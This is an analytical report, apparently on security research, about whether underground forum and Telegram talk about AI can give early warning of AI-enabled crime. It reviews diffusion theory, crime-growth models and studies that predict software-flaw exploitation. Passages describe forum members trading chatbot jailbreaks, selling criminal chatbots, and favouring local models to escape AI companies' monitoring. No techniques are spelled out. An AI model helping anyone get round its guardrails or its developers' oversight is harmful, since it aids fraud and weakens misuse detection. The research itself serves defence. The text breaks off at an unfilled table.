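# Underground forum talk as an early warning of dangerous AI uplift

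## Forums, uplift and early warning: the background

Underground forums are online boards where people discuss hacking and crime and trade the tools for both. Some are on the open web, and others can be reached only through anonymity software such as Tor. Security companies, police and academics read them to learn what offenders are buying, selling and worrying about. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of the posts they read have been about artificial intelligence. Members ask which chatbot will help with a fraud, advertise chatbots that supposedly refuse no request, and complain that the code they got does not run.

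Some readers treat such posts as an early sign that AI is making people more dangerous. This practice comes from threat intelligence, the collection and analysis of information about attackers. Companies sell it, and governments and AI developers also produce it. In its *Deep and Dark Web Monitoring Guide*, Netcraft offers clients "early warning signals that can prevent incidents", alongside searches for their stolen passwords and card numbers. Unlike a stolen password on a forum, which is already what the client fears, a post about AI is only evidence of a possible danger. Its value as a warning depends on who wrote it, what that person could have done without AI, and whether it came before any harm.

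### The forums and their neighbours

A forum is divided into boards on broad subjects. Each board holds threads, which consist of an opening post and any replies. In *Crime VIP*, Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2026) describe an invitation-only Russian-English forum that they call XIN. They spent five years copying it through a single account, slowly enough to pass for a human visitor, and collected about 1.3 million posts written between February 2005 and August 2025. About 72% of the posts are in Russian and 14% in English. Threads are short, with a median of three posts. The "other topics" board was the busiest until 2013. Buying and selling then took over, and auctions have drawn the most posts since 2023.

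The goods sold on such forums include malware (harmful software) and exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of it or has fixed it. Vendors give free samples to trusted members, whose reviews sway other buyers. Members can take disputes over deals to an arbitration board, and the one on XIN has grown busier in recent years. People also use the forums to teach one another, show off, look for work and talk about games.

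Forums differ most in whom they let in. Anyone can browse an open forum or register for free, while a closed one requires an invitation or a substantial fee. Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil argue that these barriers keep out people who are only curious and make members feel safer discussing crime. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) place HackForums at the beginners' end of the range and the vetted boards Exploit, XSS and RAMP at the other end. RAMP had sections for access to company networks, stolen data and partnerships in ransomware, which locks or steals a victim's files for payment. It ran from late 2021 until the FBI seized it on 28 January 2026, according to Comparitech's *Inside RAMP*.

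A closed forum can still be large. *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums* (Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier, smaller copy of XIN and reported about 85,000 registered members, of whom about 34,000 had ever posted. It also reported that members discussed some subjects only in Russian, so an analyst who reads only the English posts misses them.

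Marketplaces are more like online shops, with listings and little conversation. Archetyp Market, a drug marketplace, had more than 600,000 users when police closed it in June 2025, as Europol reports in *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026). Europol describes forums as the place where aspiring offenders get started, find tutorials and recruiters, and regroup after a market closes.

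Much of the same activity now takes place on Telegram, a messaging service. Its groups and channels may be public, open only by invitation link, or subject to an administrator's approval (*TeleHunt*, 2026). *DarkGram* (2024) covered 339 criminal channels with over 23.8 million subscribers in total, though this figure can count the same person many times. *Where is Dmitry going?* (Allodi and colleagues, 2024) sorted the Telegram links that forum members post and found that private communication was by far the most common use. Deals that begin in a public thread therefore often continue in private, where outsiders cannot read them.

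In November 2025, Flare, the company that supplied Dupont and colleagues with data, was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces, along with more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 Telegram channels. Analysts search such collections by keyword or with AI tools and read only a small selection.

These conversations cover several kinds of AI tools. Mainstream chatbots have guardrails, which are training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Members swap ways of getting past these guardrails, called jailbreaks. Sellers offer criminal AI products, which are chatbots or other tools advertised for crime, such as WormGPT. Some researchers call these products "Dark AI". Other members favour open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how the model is used.

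### What uplift means

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI tool than with the other resources available. This difference is counterfactual, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the tool on the same occasion. Researchers therefore run human uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI tool with people who do not on the same task.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose expressing uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is how well people perform with AI and H is how well they perform with ordinary tools such as a search engine. A value of 1 means no uplift. If 10% of people complete a task without AI and 30% complete it with AI, the ratio is 3 and the difference is 20 percentage points. A rise from 1% to 3% gives the same ratio but a difference of only 2 points, so the ratio means little without the starting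 level. If nobody succeeds without AI, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a sign of a new capability, which calls for the closest scrutiny.

AI uplift has to be measured against what offenders could do without AI, and forum users can already do a lot. Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil point out that an offender no longer needs technical expertise, because the parts of an attack are sold as services and ready-made tools. A beginner who posts working malware and credits a chatbot may have gained a good deal from it, or may have made something that others on the forum give away.

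Organisations also use "uplift" in different senses. Gipiškis and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has used it for improvements between model versions, with no human in the comparison. Researchers also disagree about who gains. On biological and chemical weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an open debate over whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or lets novices do what they could not do before.

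### From capability to harm

Discussions of AI and crime often conflate four separate claims: that a model can do a task, that someone tries to use it for that task, that they succeed, and that harm rises as a result. Each can be true while the next is false. A chatbot may be able to write a flawless fraudulent email that no fraudster requests. Fraudsters may send thousands of these emails, but filters may stop them. Or the emails may succeed but replace an older fraud that earned just as much, so victims' total losses don't change.

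*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents a risk model that separates attackers' output from the harm they cause. It estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. For example, 200 fraudsters who each make 50 attempts a year, with a 1% success rate and a loss of €1,000 per victim, would cause €100,000 of damage. If AI doubles their attempts but warier targets halve the success rate, the damage stays the same. The fraudsters could truthfully post that AI had doubled their attempts, but an analyst who took those posts as evidence of rising harm would be wrong.

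Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how AI would change these factors in one scenario. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than for probabilities of success, partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Still, forum posts bear most directly on the number of people trying something, so good forum evidence could help where the experts' estimates vary most.

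### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the outcome of interest. A coincident indicator changes at the same time as the outcome, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. For rain, a falling barometer is a leading indicator, open umbrellas are a coincident indicator, and a rising river is a lagging indicator. Lead time is the interval between a signal and the outcome it warns of, such as the hours between the barometer's fall and the first drops of rain.

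A signal is not useful just because it precedes an outcome. Suppose that it rains on 10 days in 100, and that the barometer falls before 8 of those days but also before 18 of the 90 dry ones. The base rate, meaning how common the outcome is before considering any signal, is 10%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is when the outcome is coming than when it is not. Here it is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. Of the 26 falls, 8 precede rain, so a fall raises the chance of rain from 10% to about 31%. That is useful information, but a dry day still follows a fall more than twice as often as a rainy one does. If the outcome is rarer, a larger share of the same instrument's alarms will be false.

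Forum posts about AI can fall anywhere in this sequence. A seller may offer a tool that nobody has used yet, a member may describe a fraud already under way, and another may link to a newspaper story about an attack the month before. A simple count of posts that mention AI adds all of these together.

### Four sources of evidence

There are four kinds of evidence about AI and crime. Forum talk is what members write about the tools they want, use, sell or distrust. Laboratory tests measure what a model, or a person with a model, can do under controlled conditions. They include red-teaming, which the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines as dedicated people looking for weaknesses and openings for misuse. Platform misuse data is what an AI company learns about abuse from the accounts and conversations on its own service. Incident records describe events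 in which AI has already led to injury, loss or disruption.

These sources cover different stages between capability and harm. Laboratory tests mostly measure capability, while forums and company data show attempts and sometimes successes. Incident records come closest to measuring harm, but they lag behind it and have large gaps. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on how many attacks on large financial firms involved AI. Forum warnings are therefore hard to check even in hindsight, because the outcomes they should have predicted are poorly counted.

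### The case for watching, and the case against

People who favour watching forums point out that at least some of the writers are real offenders with money at stake, because buyers lose money on tools that fail and sellers with bad reviews lose customers. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), whose Cambridge-led study *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* found little disruption of cybercrime up to mid-2026, consider laboratory demonstrations a poor guide to what criminals adopt. Most forum members may be unable to do what experienced researchers achieve in a well-funded laboratory, or may find it more expensive than old scripts that already work.

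Supporters also point to timing, because forum discussions often concern the early stages of an attack, when someone is testing a program or first offering it for sale. Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil cite research in which knowledge often appeared on forums before it appeared in threat-intelligence reports. That finding concerns hacking in general, and a post that appears before a report can still come after the first victim was attacked.

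Open-weight models are another reason to study forums. An AI company can monitor its own service, but no company can see how people use a model they have downloaded. Dupont and colleagues found that forum members value locally run models partly for this protection from monitoring. A post may then be the only outward sign of misuse until a victim appears. Outsiders can also check forum research more easily than company reports. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre licenses its collection of posts to other academics, whereas AI companies generally don't share the data behind their misuse reports, as Hughes and colleagues note.

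Critics answer that the posts are a poor record of what people do. Sellers exaggerate, and members gain status by sounding capable. Hughes and colleagues caution that people are bad at judging improvements in their own productivity, so even honest posts can mislead. Many beginners post on open boards, which are the easiest to collect data from, while more serious offenders gather in closed ones. Dupont and colleagues warn that undercover analysts must post regularly to keep their cover, so an unknown share of the talk about AI comes from people monitoring it.

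Critics worry most about secrecy. Someone with a method that works has good reason to keep it from rivals and police, which would leave the forums with common knowledge and failed experiments. Europol sees users moving from older forums to smaller, invitation-only spaces, so less of their talk may be visible. Hughes and colleagues accept that open forums do not show closed groups or people who talk only in private. But they reply that if members were making real gains, a secondary market in tools, adaptations or services would normally have appeared on the forums, because earlier advances spread that way. This reply works best for methods that earn more when sold than when used, since a group that profits more from using a method has no reason to create such a market.

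## How a new AI capability reaches a forum, and when

A company or research group usually releases a model with a new capability first, and forum members start using it later. Some of the steps in between produce no posts, so how much warning a post gives depends on how many of those steps have already happened when someone writes it.

### Forums adapt what others invent

*A "sophisticated attack"?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) divides the people around cybercrime by the work they do. Researchers find new kinds of attack, which academics and security companies usually publish and states keep secret. Skilled intruders, who may be criminals, state groups or paid testers, combine known attacks to break into a particular target. Tool builders package attacks into programs and services. Entrepreneurs, who often know little about the technology, buy these products and run the schemes that cause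 most of the direct harm. Beginners follow guides. Criminals very rarely create a new type of attack, so most knowledge flows down this chain towards the forums.

Hughes and colleagues take the same view of AI. Forum members have no research budgets, and practically none of them could build a leading language model, so they adapt commercial and open-weight ones. They innovate instead in business models, fraud scripts and ways of avoiding detection. Published research can reach them quickly. In one of the threads that Dupont and colleagues collected, an XSS member linked in July 2025 to an academic paper on jailbreaking from the previous month.

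A forum is therefore seldom the first place to learn that a capability exists, but its posts can be evidence that people with criminal aims have taken an interest. The lead time this gives depends largely on how much work it takes to turn the capability into a usable tool. Collier and Clayton report that most truly novel attacks never see wide use, or take years to reach it. An analyst who raised the alarm at the first mention of each would have plenty of time but would usually be wrong. When a flaw is trivial to exploit and sits in widely used software, as with Heartbleed in 2014 and Log4Shell in 2021, mass attacks can begin within hours, so forum talk gives almost no lead time.

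AI tools can fall at either end of this range. A model that needs retraining and expert prompting resembles the slow cases, while anyone can use a consumer chatbot or image generator on the day it is released.

### The steps from release to saturation

The table sets out an idealised path. A real capability may skip steps or stop at any of them.

| Step | What appears on a forum, and who posts it | Timing |
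|---|---|---|
| Model release | News links and speculation, from members of all levels | Before harm |
| First trials by skilled users | Little, perhaps a technical question or a test result | Usually before harm |
| Private use | Almost nothing, except recruitment or purchases that hint at it | During the first harm |
| First public mention | A claim or demonstration from a member who wants status, or a question from one who has heard a rumour | After the first harm if private use succeeded, but before wider harm |
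| Sale or tutorial | Adverts, prices and guides, from tool builders and resellers | Before mass use, often after the first harm |
| Mass use | Requests for help, complaints and reviews, mostly from beginners and entrepreneurs | During widespread harm |
| Saturation | Complaints about falling income, and free copies of old methods | After harm has become widespread |

Suppose a company releases a model in January and a skilled group starts defrauding people with it in March. The first forum post about the method appears in June, and large numbers of beginners take it up the following January. The post comes three months after the first fraud and seven months before the widespread fraud, so it can give early warning only of the widespread fraud. Estimates of lead time therefore need to specify the harm being predicted.

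Offenders can use a new AI capability privately because many of them work in organised groups. Lusthaus (2025) describes some of these groups as cybercriminal firms. Examples include DarkSide and REvil, which carried out the ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya in 2021. A firm can test a method, train its staff to use it and profit from it without telling outsiders.

The record since ChatGPT's release partly fits this path. Hughes and colleagues found that threads about the quality of chatbots' writing, automated articles and the detection of AI text increased first. Threads about jailbreaks, WormGPT and the resale of OpenAI credit increased a few months later, so discussion came before trade. Both increases came after the models were public. Members began adopting Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers in January 2026, at about the same time as the legitimate software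 industry, so an analyst could have learned the timing just as well from industry news.

Dedicated AI boards appeared even later. Members of Exploit asked for one in March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and the administrators agreed. One member supported the request by saying that AI was "already an integral part of our work", in a translation that Dupont and colleagues quote. If that was true, the new board was a sign that AI use was already established.

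### Diffusion theory: who adopts, and in what order

Everett Rogers, an American sociologist, developed diffusion theory in the early 1960s to explain how new ideas and practices spread through a group. Dupont and colleagues apply it to forum talk about AI. In Rogers's account, each person's decision has five stages:

- **Knowledge:** the person learns that the innovation exists and how it works.
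- **Persuasion:** the person forms a favourable or unfavourable view of it, often with peers.
- **Decision:** the person adopts or rejects it, often after a trial.
- **Implementation:** the person puts it to use.
- **Confirmation:** the person checks whether the benefits have arrived, then adapts the innovation or gives it up.

Forum posts come from all of these stages. One XSS member who had read news stories about a criminal chatbot asked whether it existed, which is a knowledge-stage question. A seller on Exploit claimed to have built an AI phone caller for bank fraud, which would be implementation if true. Members who complain that they can't maintain the code an AI wrote for them have reached confirmation. Only posts from the last two stages describe use, and counting keywords does not separate them from the rest.

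Rogers also identified five perceived attributes that affect how fast people adopt something. Relative advantage is how much better it seems than what they already have, and for chatbots this is smaller where ready-made scripts already work. Compatibility is how well it fits their needs and values. This is reduced because AI companies can read what users type, and an XSS member warned others to treat each chat as an interview at a police station. Complexity is how hard it is to understand and use. Trialability is how easily people can experiment with it, which is high for chatbots because anyone can try one cheaply. Observability is how visible its results are to others, which is low because offenders hide their results. Low observability slows the spread of a method and leaves analysts with less to read.

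Finally, Rogers sorted adopters by when they adopt. Innovators are the first 2.5%, followed by early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). He got these shares by dividing a bell curve of adoption times at whole standard deviations from the average. Adding them up over time gives an S-shaped curve, in which total adoption rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The shares are only a rough guide, and real innovations spread along steeper or flatter curves.

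Dupont and colleagues concluded that malicious AI was still at the innovator stage in mid-2025, with expertise limited to a small core of users. That judgement is difficult to make while adoption is still under way, because each stage is defined as a percentage of everyone who will eventually adopt. If 200 members of a 10,000-member forum use a tool, they are innovators if every member will eventually use it, but adoption is already halfway through if only 400 ever will. A count of posts also doesn't directly show how many members currently use the tool.

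Criminals also face obstacles that the farmers and doctors often studied in diffusion research do not. Dupont and colleagues call these "change retardants" and include among them rumours, contradictory information, fear of arrest and publicity about failures. The researchers suggest that police could add to them by flooding markets with bogus AI products and planting stories of AI tools that exposed their users. If police did this, forum posts would become less reliable for early warning, because police would have made some of them up.

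The same researchers propose an early-warning system that would look for re-invention, meaning changes users make to an innovation to suit their own purposes. A member who has adapted a model to rehearse frauds on particular organisations has done more than one who repeats a news story. Tracking re-invention would probably raise fewer false alarms than tracking mentions of AI, but the warning would come later, because people usually adapt a tool after they start using it.

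### The six-stage model: whether a crime can grow

Many people can adopt a tool without causing much more harm. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) address this by treating cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and asking what allows a new crime to grow. Their model has six parts: preconditions that make the crime possible, barriers to entry, pathways to scale, bottlenecks that hold growth back, absent or weak defenders, and the saturation that finally limits growth.

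Automated article writing illustrates the model. Forum members had long made advertising money by filling websites with cheap text and pushing them up Google's rankings. Chatbots that wrote fluent prose were the new precondition. Barriers to entry were low, since members already had page templates and needed no programming skill to ask for text. The pathway to scale was generating hundreds of pages instead of a few. Human editing was a bottleneck because unedited pages tended to rank badly. Google acted as a defender by marking down poor content. Saturation came as more pages competed for the same readers and Google's own AI summaries kept some readers from clicking through. Hughes and colleagues found members complaining of falling income from 2024 onwards.

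An analyst who uses this model would look for posts about whatever currently limits a crime. If fraudsters can already write convincing emails faster than they can turn them into money, one credible post about a faster way to move stolen money could matter more than a hundred about better emails, which would be weak evidence of future losses. The model's creators hope it can help predict which new crimes will succeed, and they cite ransomware as the kind of development it should identify. Making such a prediction requires knowledge of the whole business, much of which forum members may never discuss.

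The model also gives a reason to expect slow development. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers point out that a criminal gang cannot raise venture capital and has to fund new products from its profits. They compare such a gang to "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". The lack of capital limits gangs that want to build their own AI, but it matters much less to gangs that rent a commercial AI model, because the AI company has already paid for the development.

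### Would a working tool create a market?

Hughes and colleagues expect real gains from AI to show up as trade because of how cybercrime developed. When programmers sold attack tools that were hard to use, other people started charging for help setting them up. Sellers then found it more profitable to offer the tool and the help together as a service. If AI could now run the servers behind criminal services, or automate the laundering of their proceeds, guides should appear first and paid services soon after. Up to the end of 2025, the researchers found no such market on the forums they studied.

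This absence is some evidence because sellers did advertise other AI products on the same forums. Members resold chatbot accounts and offered AI-generated sexual images for about a dollar each. Since January 2026 they have also advertised AI "skills", which are reusable instructions for a particular task, and services that remove the watermarks AI companies put on images. This later growth in trade also shows that an argument from absence can quickly go out of date.

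People may keep valuable methods to themselves. A forum member quoted by Hughes and colleagues said that the few who succeed at online money-making schemes avoid attention, while some of the mediocre pretend to be successful and set themselves up as gurus. But secrecy may only delay a method's sale. Collier and Clayton note that a very successful group sometimes automates its method and sells it as a service. Programmers also give away scripts that have lost much of their effect, so a free guide may appear after the most profitable period has ended.

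Another reply is that sellers have moved off the forums. Hughes and colleagues accept that some communities may now meet on Discord, Telegram or YouTube, but answer that forums are still large, active markets and that a major change elsewhere would spread to them. That answer is reasonable for mass-market products, which sellers have to advertise where many customers can see them, but less convincing for a service that needs only ten rich customers.

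The most serious difficulty is that a capable AI agent can remove the need for a middleman. When forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces as a human would, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own agents. No local market developed because the mainstream product already did much of the job. The old market for help existed because tools were hard to use. As AI tools become easier to use, a working method is less likely to create such a market, so the absence of a market becomes weaker evidence that nothing works. That inference was therefore stronger for the chatbots of 2023 than it is for the agents of 2026.

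Demand might then appear for goods that an agent cannot produce itself. Hughes and colleagues report a notable increase since January 2026 in talk about phone farms (collections of real handsets that run many accounts) and residential proxies (which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes). Both predate current AI tools, but the researchers think AI has contributed substantially to their growing prominence. An analyst who searched only for the names of AI products would miss many of these posts.

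### Why talk can fall as a method succeeds

People ask most of their questions about a method while they are learning it. The number of posts may therefore follow the number of new users rather than the total number of users. Suppose that 1,000 people will eventually use a method, that each asks one question when they start, and that Rogers's five groups start in five successive quarters. The forum receives 25 questions in the first quarter, then 135, 340, 340 and 160, while the total number of users grows from 25 to 160, 500, 840 and 1,000. In the last quarter, the number of questions falls by more than half even though the number of users is at its highest.

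Hughes and colleagues think something like this happened with automated article writing. Threads on the subject peaked early and then declined steadily. Based on their reading of the posts, they argue that members first shared strategies and reported successes, then had less to discuss as their methods matured. They see the decline as a possible sign of fairly successful adoption.

The decline could have other explanations. Members were complaining about lower income by 2024, so some may have given up. Several forums were also losing visitors, which would reduce threads on almost any subject. The counts are small too, with no AI topic exceeding 100 threads in a month, and the sorting software left many threads without a topic.

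Talk about criminal AI products has also declined since early 2024, but the researchers draw the opposite conclusion from that decline. Members had described those products as not particularly useful, and most of the discussion moved to jailbreaks for mainstream models. The two declines look alike on a chart, and the researchers could distinguish them only by reading the posts. Even the posts about automated articles are mixed, since members with working routines still reported a lot of manual editing and uneven results. The number of machine-written pages and the income they earned would be better evidence of success, but both figures would have to come from outside the forums.

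## What a forum warning is worth: the record with software flaws

Records of AI-enabled harm are too patchy to test forum warnings against, but attacks that use software flaws are much better documented. Each published flaw gets an identifier, known as a CVE number, and security companies and government agencies list the flaws that attackers have used. Researchers can therefore check, across thousands of flaws, whether those mentioned on underground forums were more likely to be used in attacks, and whether the mentions came before the attacks.

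### How to score a warning

Suppose an analyst raises an alarm about some flaws and later learns which ones attackers used. Each flaw is then a true positive (TP, an alarm and an attack), a false positive (FP, an alarm but no attack), a false negative (FN, an attack but no alarm) or a true negative (TN, neither). The usual measures are all calculated from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
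|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of attacked flaws that had an alarm |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of unattacked flaws that had an alarm |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of alarms that were right |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | A single score that is high only if precision and recall both are |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | True positive rate / false positive rate | How far an alarm should raise the odds of an attack |
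| Likelihood ratio of silence | (1 − true positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate) | How far the lack of an alarm should lower them |

Bayes' rule combines the likelihood ratio with the base rate. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to the probability.

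One model that used forum data had a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 13%. Suppose an analyst applies it to 10,000 flaws, of which attackers will use 2%. The model raises an alarm for 180 of the 200 flaws that attackers will use and for 1,274 of the 9,800 that they won't, so only 180 of the 1,454 alarms, or about 12%, are right. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds that attackers will use a flaw by 90/13, or about 6.9. This raises the odds from 2/98, or about 0.020, to about 0.14, which is a probability of 12%. If attackers used 10% of flaws instead, 43% of the alarms would be right.

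An alarm that is right 12% of the time can still be worth acting on. If fixing a flaw always prevents the attack, acting on every alarm saves money overall when an attack would cost more than about eight times as much as the fix.

### Why accuracy needs a lead time

None of these measures includes time. A system that raised each alarm an hour after the attack could score perfectly without preventing any attacks. The length of the forecast period also matters, because an attack is more likely within ten years than within a week. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public forecast that the organisation FIRST updates daily, gives the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days (*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 2025).

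The lead time defenders need depends on how quickly they can respond. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (Moreno-Vera, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which half of industrial control systems still lacked a patch 60 days after a flaw's publication. A warning three weeks ahead would come too late for many of their operators.

*Early Warnings of Cyber Threats in Online Discussions* (Sapienza, Shakarian and colleagues, 2018) describes a warning system whose lead times varied widely. Every hour, the system collected tweets from 69 security experts and discarded ordinary words and established technical terms. It kept new words that appeared alongside terms such as "botnet" or "phishing" and searched for those words on nearly 200 forums and marketplaces. It produced 661 alerts between September 2016 and January 2017. For about 84% of them, at least three of five annotators judged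 that the alert concerned a real threat.

That 84% measures relevance more than foresight. The annotators accepted any threat that was "imminent or current", so an alert about an attack already under way counted as a success. The researchers did not compare the system with a simpler method or measure how many threats it missed.

Their best example is Mirai, malware that takes over devices such as cameras and home routers. The system flagged the word "Mirai" on 5 September 2016, 46 days before attackers used the malware to make hundreds of popular websites unreachable. (The researchers give the lead time as 49 days, but their dates are 46 days apart.) But the system flagged the ransomware WannaCry only on the day of the attack in May 2017, and a data breach at an adult website a day after newspapers reported it. Judging the system by Mirai alone would make it look far more useful than it was.

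Forums contributed less to these alerts than the experts did. Mirai's source code appeared on a forum on 30 September, three weeks before the attack but 25 days after the experts' tweets. At least eight of the eleven threats the researchers list as the system's main successes had no forum or marketplace mentions.

### Do forum mentions predict attacks?

*Proactive Identification of Cybersecurity Threats Using Online Sources* (Almukaynizi, 2019) gives a full account of the study behind the 90% and 13% figures, which first appeared in 2017. The study covered 12,598 flaws published in 2015 and 2016. The researchers counted a flaw as attacked if the security company Symantec had issued a signature for detecting attacks on it. Only 306 flaws, or 2.4%, met this test.

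The researchers gave a machine-learning model the official description and severity score of each flaw. They also recorded whether each flaw appeared in an archive of demonstration code, in the listings of a scheme that pays people to report flaws, or on any of more than 120 forums and marketplaces. They trained the model on the earliest 70% of the flaws and tested it on the rest.

*Patch before exploited* (Almukaynizi, Nunes and colleagues, 2019) calls its model "highly effective as an early predictor" and reports side by side that it had an F1 score of 0.40, caught 90% of attacked flaws and had a false positive rate of 13%. No single setting produced all three figures. The F1 score comes from a setting with a precision of 45% and a recall of 35%. The best F1 score from severity ratings alone was 0.15. The 90% and 13% figures come from a more permissive setting.

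The researchers left out attacked flaws with no known attack date, which lowered the base rate in this test to 1.2%. At that rate, about 8% of the permissive setting's alarms would be right. The stricter setting has a false positive rate of only about 0.5% and a likelihood ratio of about 67, but it misses nearly two-thirds of the attacked flaws.

Neither result is strong evidence about forums. Only four flaws in the test set came from forums and marketplaces, so the model's performance must have depended almost entirely on other information. To examine forum data separately, the researchers had to mix older and newer flaws instead of keeping them in time order. This gave them 32 attacked flaws that forum or marketplace users had mentioned. The model caught 12 of them with or without the forum data, but adding that data raised precision from 23% to 67%, cutting false alarms from about 40 to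 about 6.

This is the study's most encouraging result for forum monitoring, but it comes from few cases and covers only flaws that someone had already mentioned. The model could also learn from later events when predicting earlier ones.

But many of the mentions came after the attacks, too late to serve as warnings. For attacked flaws, a little over 60% of first mentions came within 100 days of the recorded attack, before or after it, and the rest came later, up to 18 months after the attack. Demonstration code gave better warning, because nearly all the attacks on flaws with archived code came within 100 days after the code appeared.

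Who wrote a post also made a difference. In a second study, Almukaynizi used replies between forum members to map who was active and well connected, and adding this information raised recall by about 19% without reducing precision. The language of a post may matter too. Attackers used 6 of the 13 flaws mentioned in Russian, 32 of the 242 mentioned in English and 12 of the 112 mentioned in Chinese. Thirteen flaws are too few to establish a reliable rate, but the difference is a reason not to weight every post equally.

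False posts can also make forum warnings less reliable. Almukaynizi simulated an adversary who copied official descriptions of flaws onto forums to trigger alarms. Without these posts, the model had a 94% chance of ranking a random attacked flaw above a random unattacked one. That chance fell to 78% when copied descriptions made up 20% of the samples and the training data contained no such posts. It fell much less when the training data included similar fakes. *A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* (2025) still lists misinformation on the dark web as an open problem.

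### Forecasting attacks on particular companies

In *Predicting Cyber Events by Leveraging Hacker Sentiment*, Deb, Lerman and Ferrara (2018) tested whether the mood on forums could help predict when a company will be attacked. They collected 432,060 English posts from 113 forums and used three standard programs to score how positive or negative each post was. They then calculated seven-day running averages of the scores for each forum and added them to a statistical model that forecast a company's security incidents from its past ones.

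The incidents came from two defence companies and were of three types: malicious software on a device, a visit to a malicious site, and a malicious email. The researchers made forecasts for each month from July 2017 to January 2018, and counted a forecast as correct if an incident occurred within roughly one to one and a half days of the predicted time. They compared forecasts separately for each company, incident type and month, which gave 42 comparisons. A forecast based on forum mood had the highest F1 score in 15 of them, or 36%.

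Models that did not use forum mood won the other contests. Some used only the company's past incidents, with or without the day of the week. Others added public counts of malicious activity or mentions of flaws on the dark web. The forum-mood models also had more chances to win. Nineteen forums appear among the monthly top fives, against five comparison models, and the best of many noisy forecasts will often look good by luck.

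Luck could also have affected which forums looked promising. The researchers looked for correlations between forum mood and incidents up to 30 days later. With 113 forums, three mood scores and 31 possible delays, there were about 10,500 correlations for each company and type of incident. About one should have a p-value below 0.0001 by chance. The forecasts for later months are a better test, but their results were unstable. In November 2017, the mood on one forum gave the best forecast of malicious software at the first company, with 38 warnings for 27 incidents and a precision of 63%. In January 2018, the same forum gave 37 warnings for one incident.

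Performance also declined for some types of incident towards the end of the period, which the researchers attribute to important forums going offline. A forecaster who relies on a few forums can lose the signal when police close one or its members move elsewhere.

Almukaynizi got better results with a different method. The method searched for rules of the form "after this kind of forum activity, this kind of attack becomes more likely" and tested them on incidents at a defence contractor. On average, its F1 score was more than 45% higher than a statistical baseline's. Together, the two studies suggest that forum data can sometimes improve a forecast, but they do not show that data from any particular forum will continue to do so.

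### Sorting posts is easier than forecasting

Some high accuracy figures are for sorting existing forum threads, which is a different task from early warning. Moreno-Vera and colleagues used CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of forum posts, and found 1,162 HackForums threads that cited a CVE number. Experts labelled most of them by hand. The labels included "proof of concept" for demonstrations, "weaponization" for working attack code, and "exploitation" for signs of real use or sale. A program trained on these labels separated exploitation threads from the other two kinds with up to 99% accuracy.

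The 99% measures the program's agreement with the experts about what a thread discussed, not how often an attack followed. A thread could count as exploitation because it offered attack code for sale, even if nobody ever used the code.

The figure may also be too high. There were only 102 exploitation threads, so the researchers duplicated examples from the smaller groups to balance the data. They describe doing this before splitting the threads into training and test sets. If they worked in that order, copies of the same thread could appear in both sets, and the program could have been tested on threads used to train it.

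A program like this can still help an analyst who has too many threads to read. It cannot provide much lead time if the threads are late, and most HackForums posts that cited a flaw appeared after the flaw was officially published.

These studies can also use only the few posts that identify a flaw. For *HACKERSIGNAL*, Ampel and Samtani (2026) assembled 6.97 million posts from 56 forums and found CVE numbers in just 1,964 of them (about 0.03%). They then hid the numbers to test whether software could match posts to flaws without them, and had search programs rank more than 340,000 official flaw descriptions for each post. A program scores 1 when the right flaw comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, 1/3 when it comes third, and so on. The average score was 0.08 for forum posts, compared with 0.71 for exploit archives, official advisories and similar documents.

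HackerSignal's matching result shows why early talk is hard to study. Someone who discusses a flaw before its publication usually has no CVE number to cite, so researchers are most likely to miss the posts that might give the longest warning. The paper does not test whether posts predict attacks.

### What forums add to public data

Defenders already have free information about flaws, so forum data is useful only if it improves on that. Almukaynizi's counts allow a rough comparison. Each row treats a flaw's appearance in one source as an alarm.

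| Source | Flaws it contained | Attacked flaws among them | True positive rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
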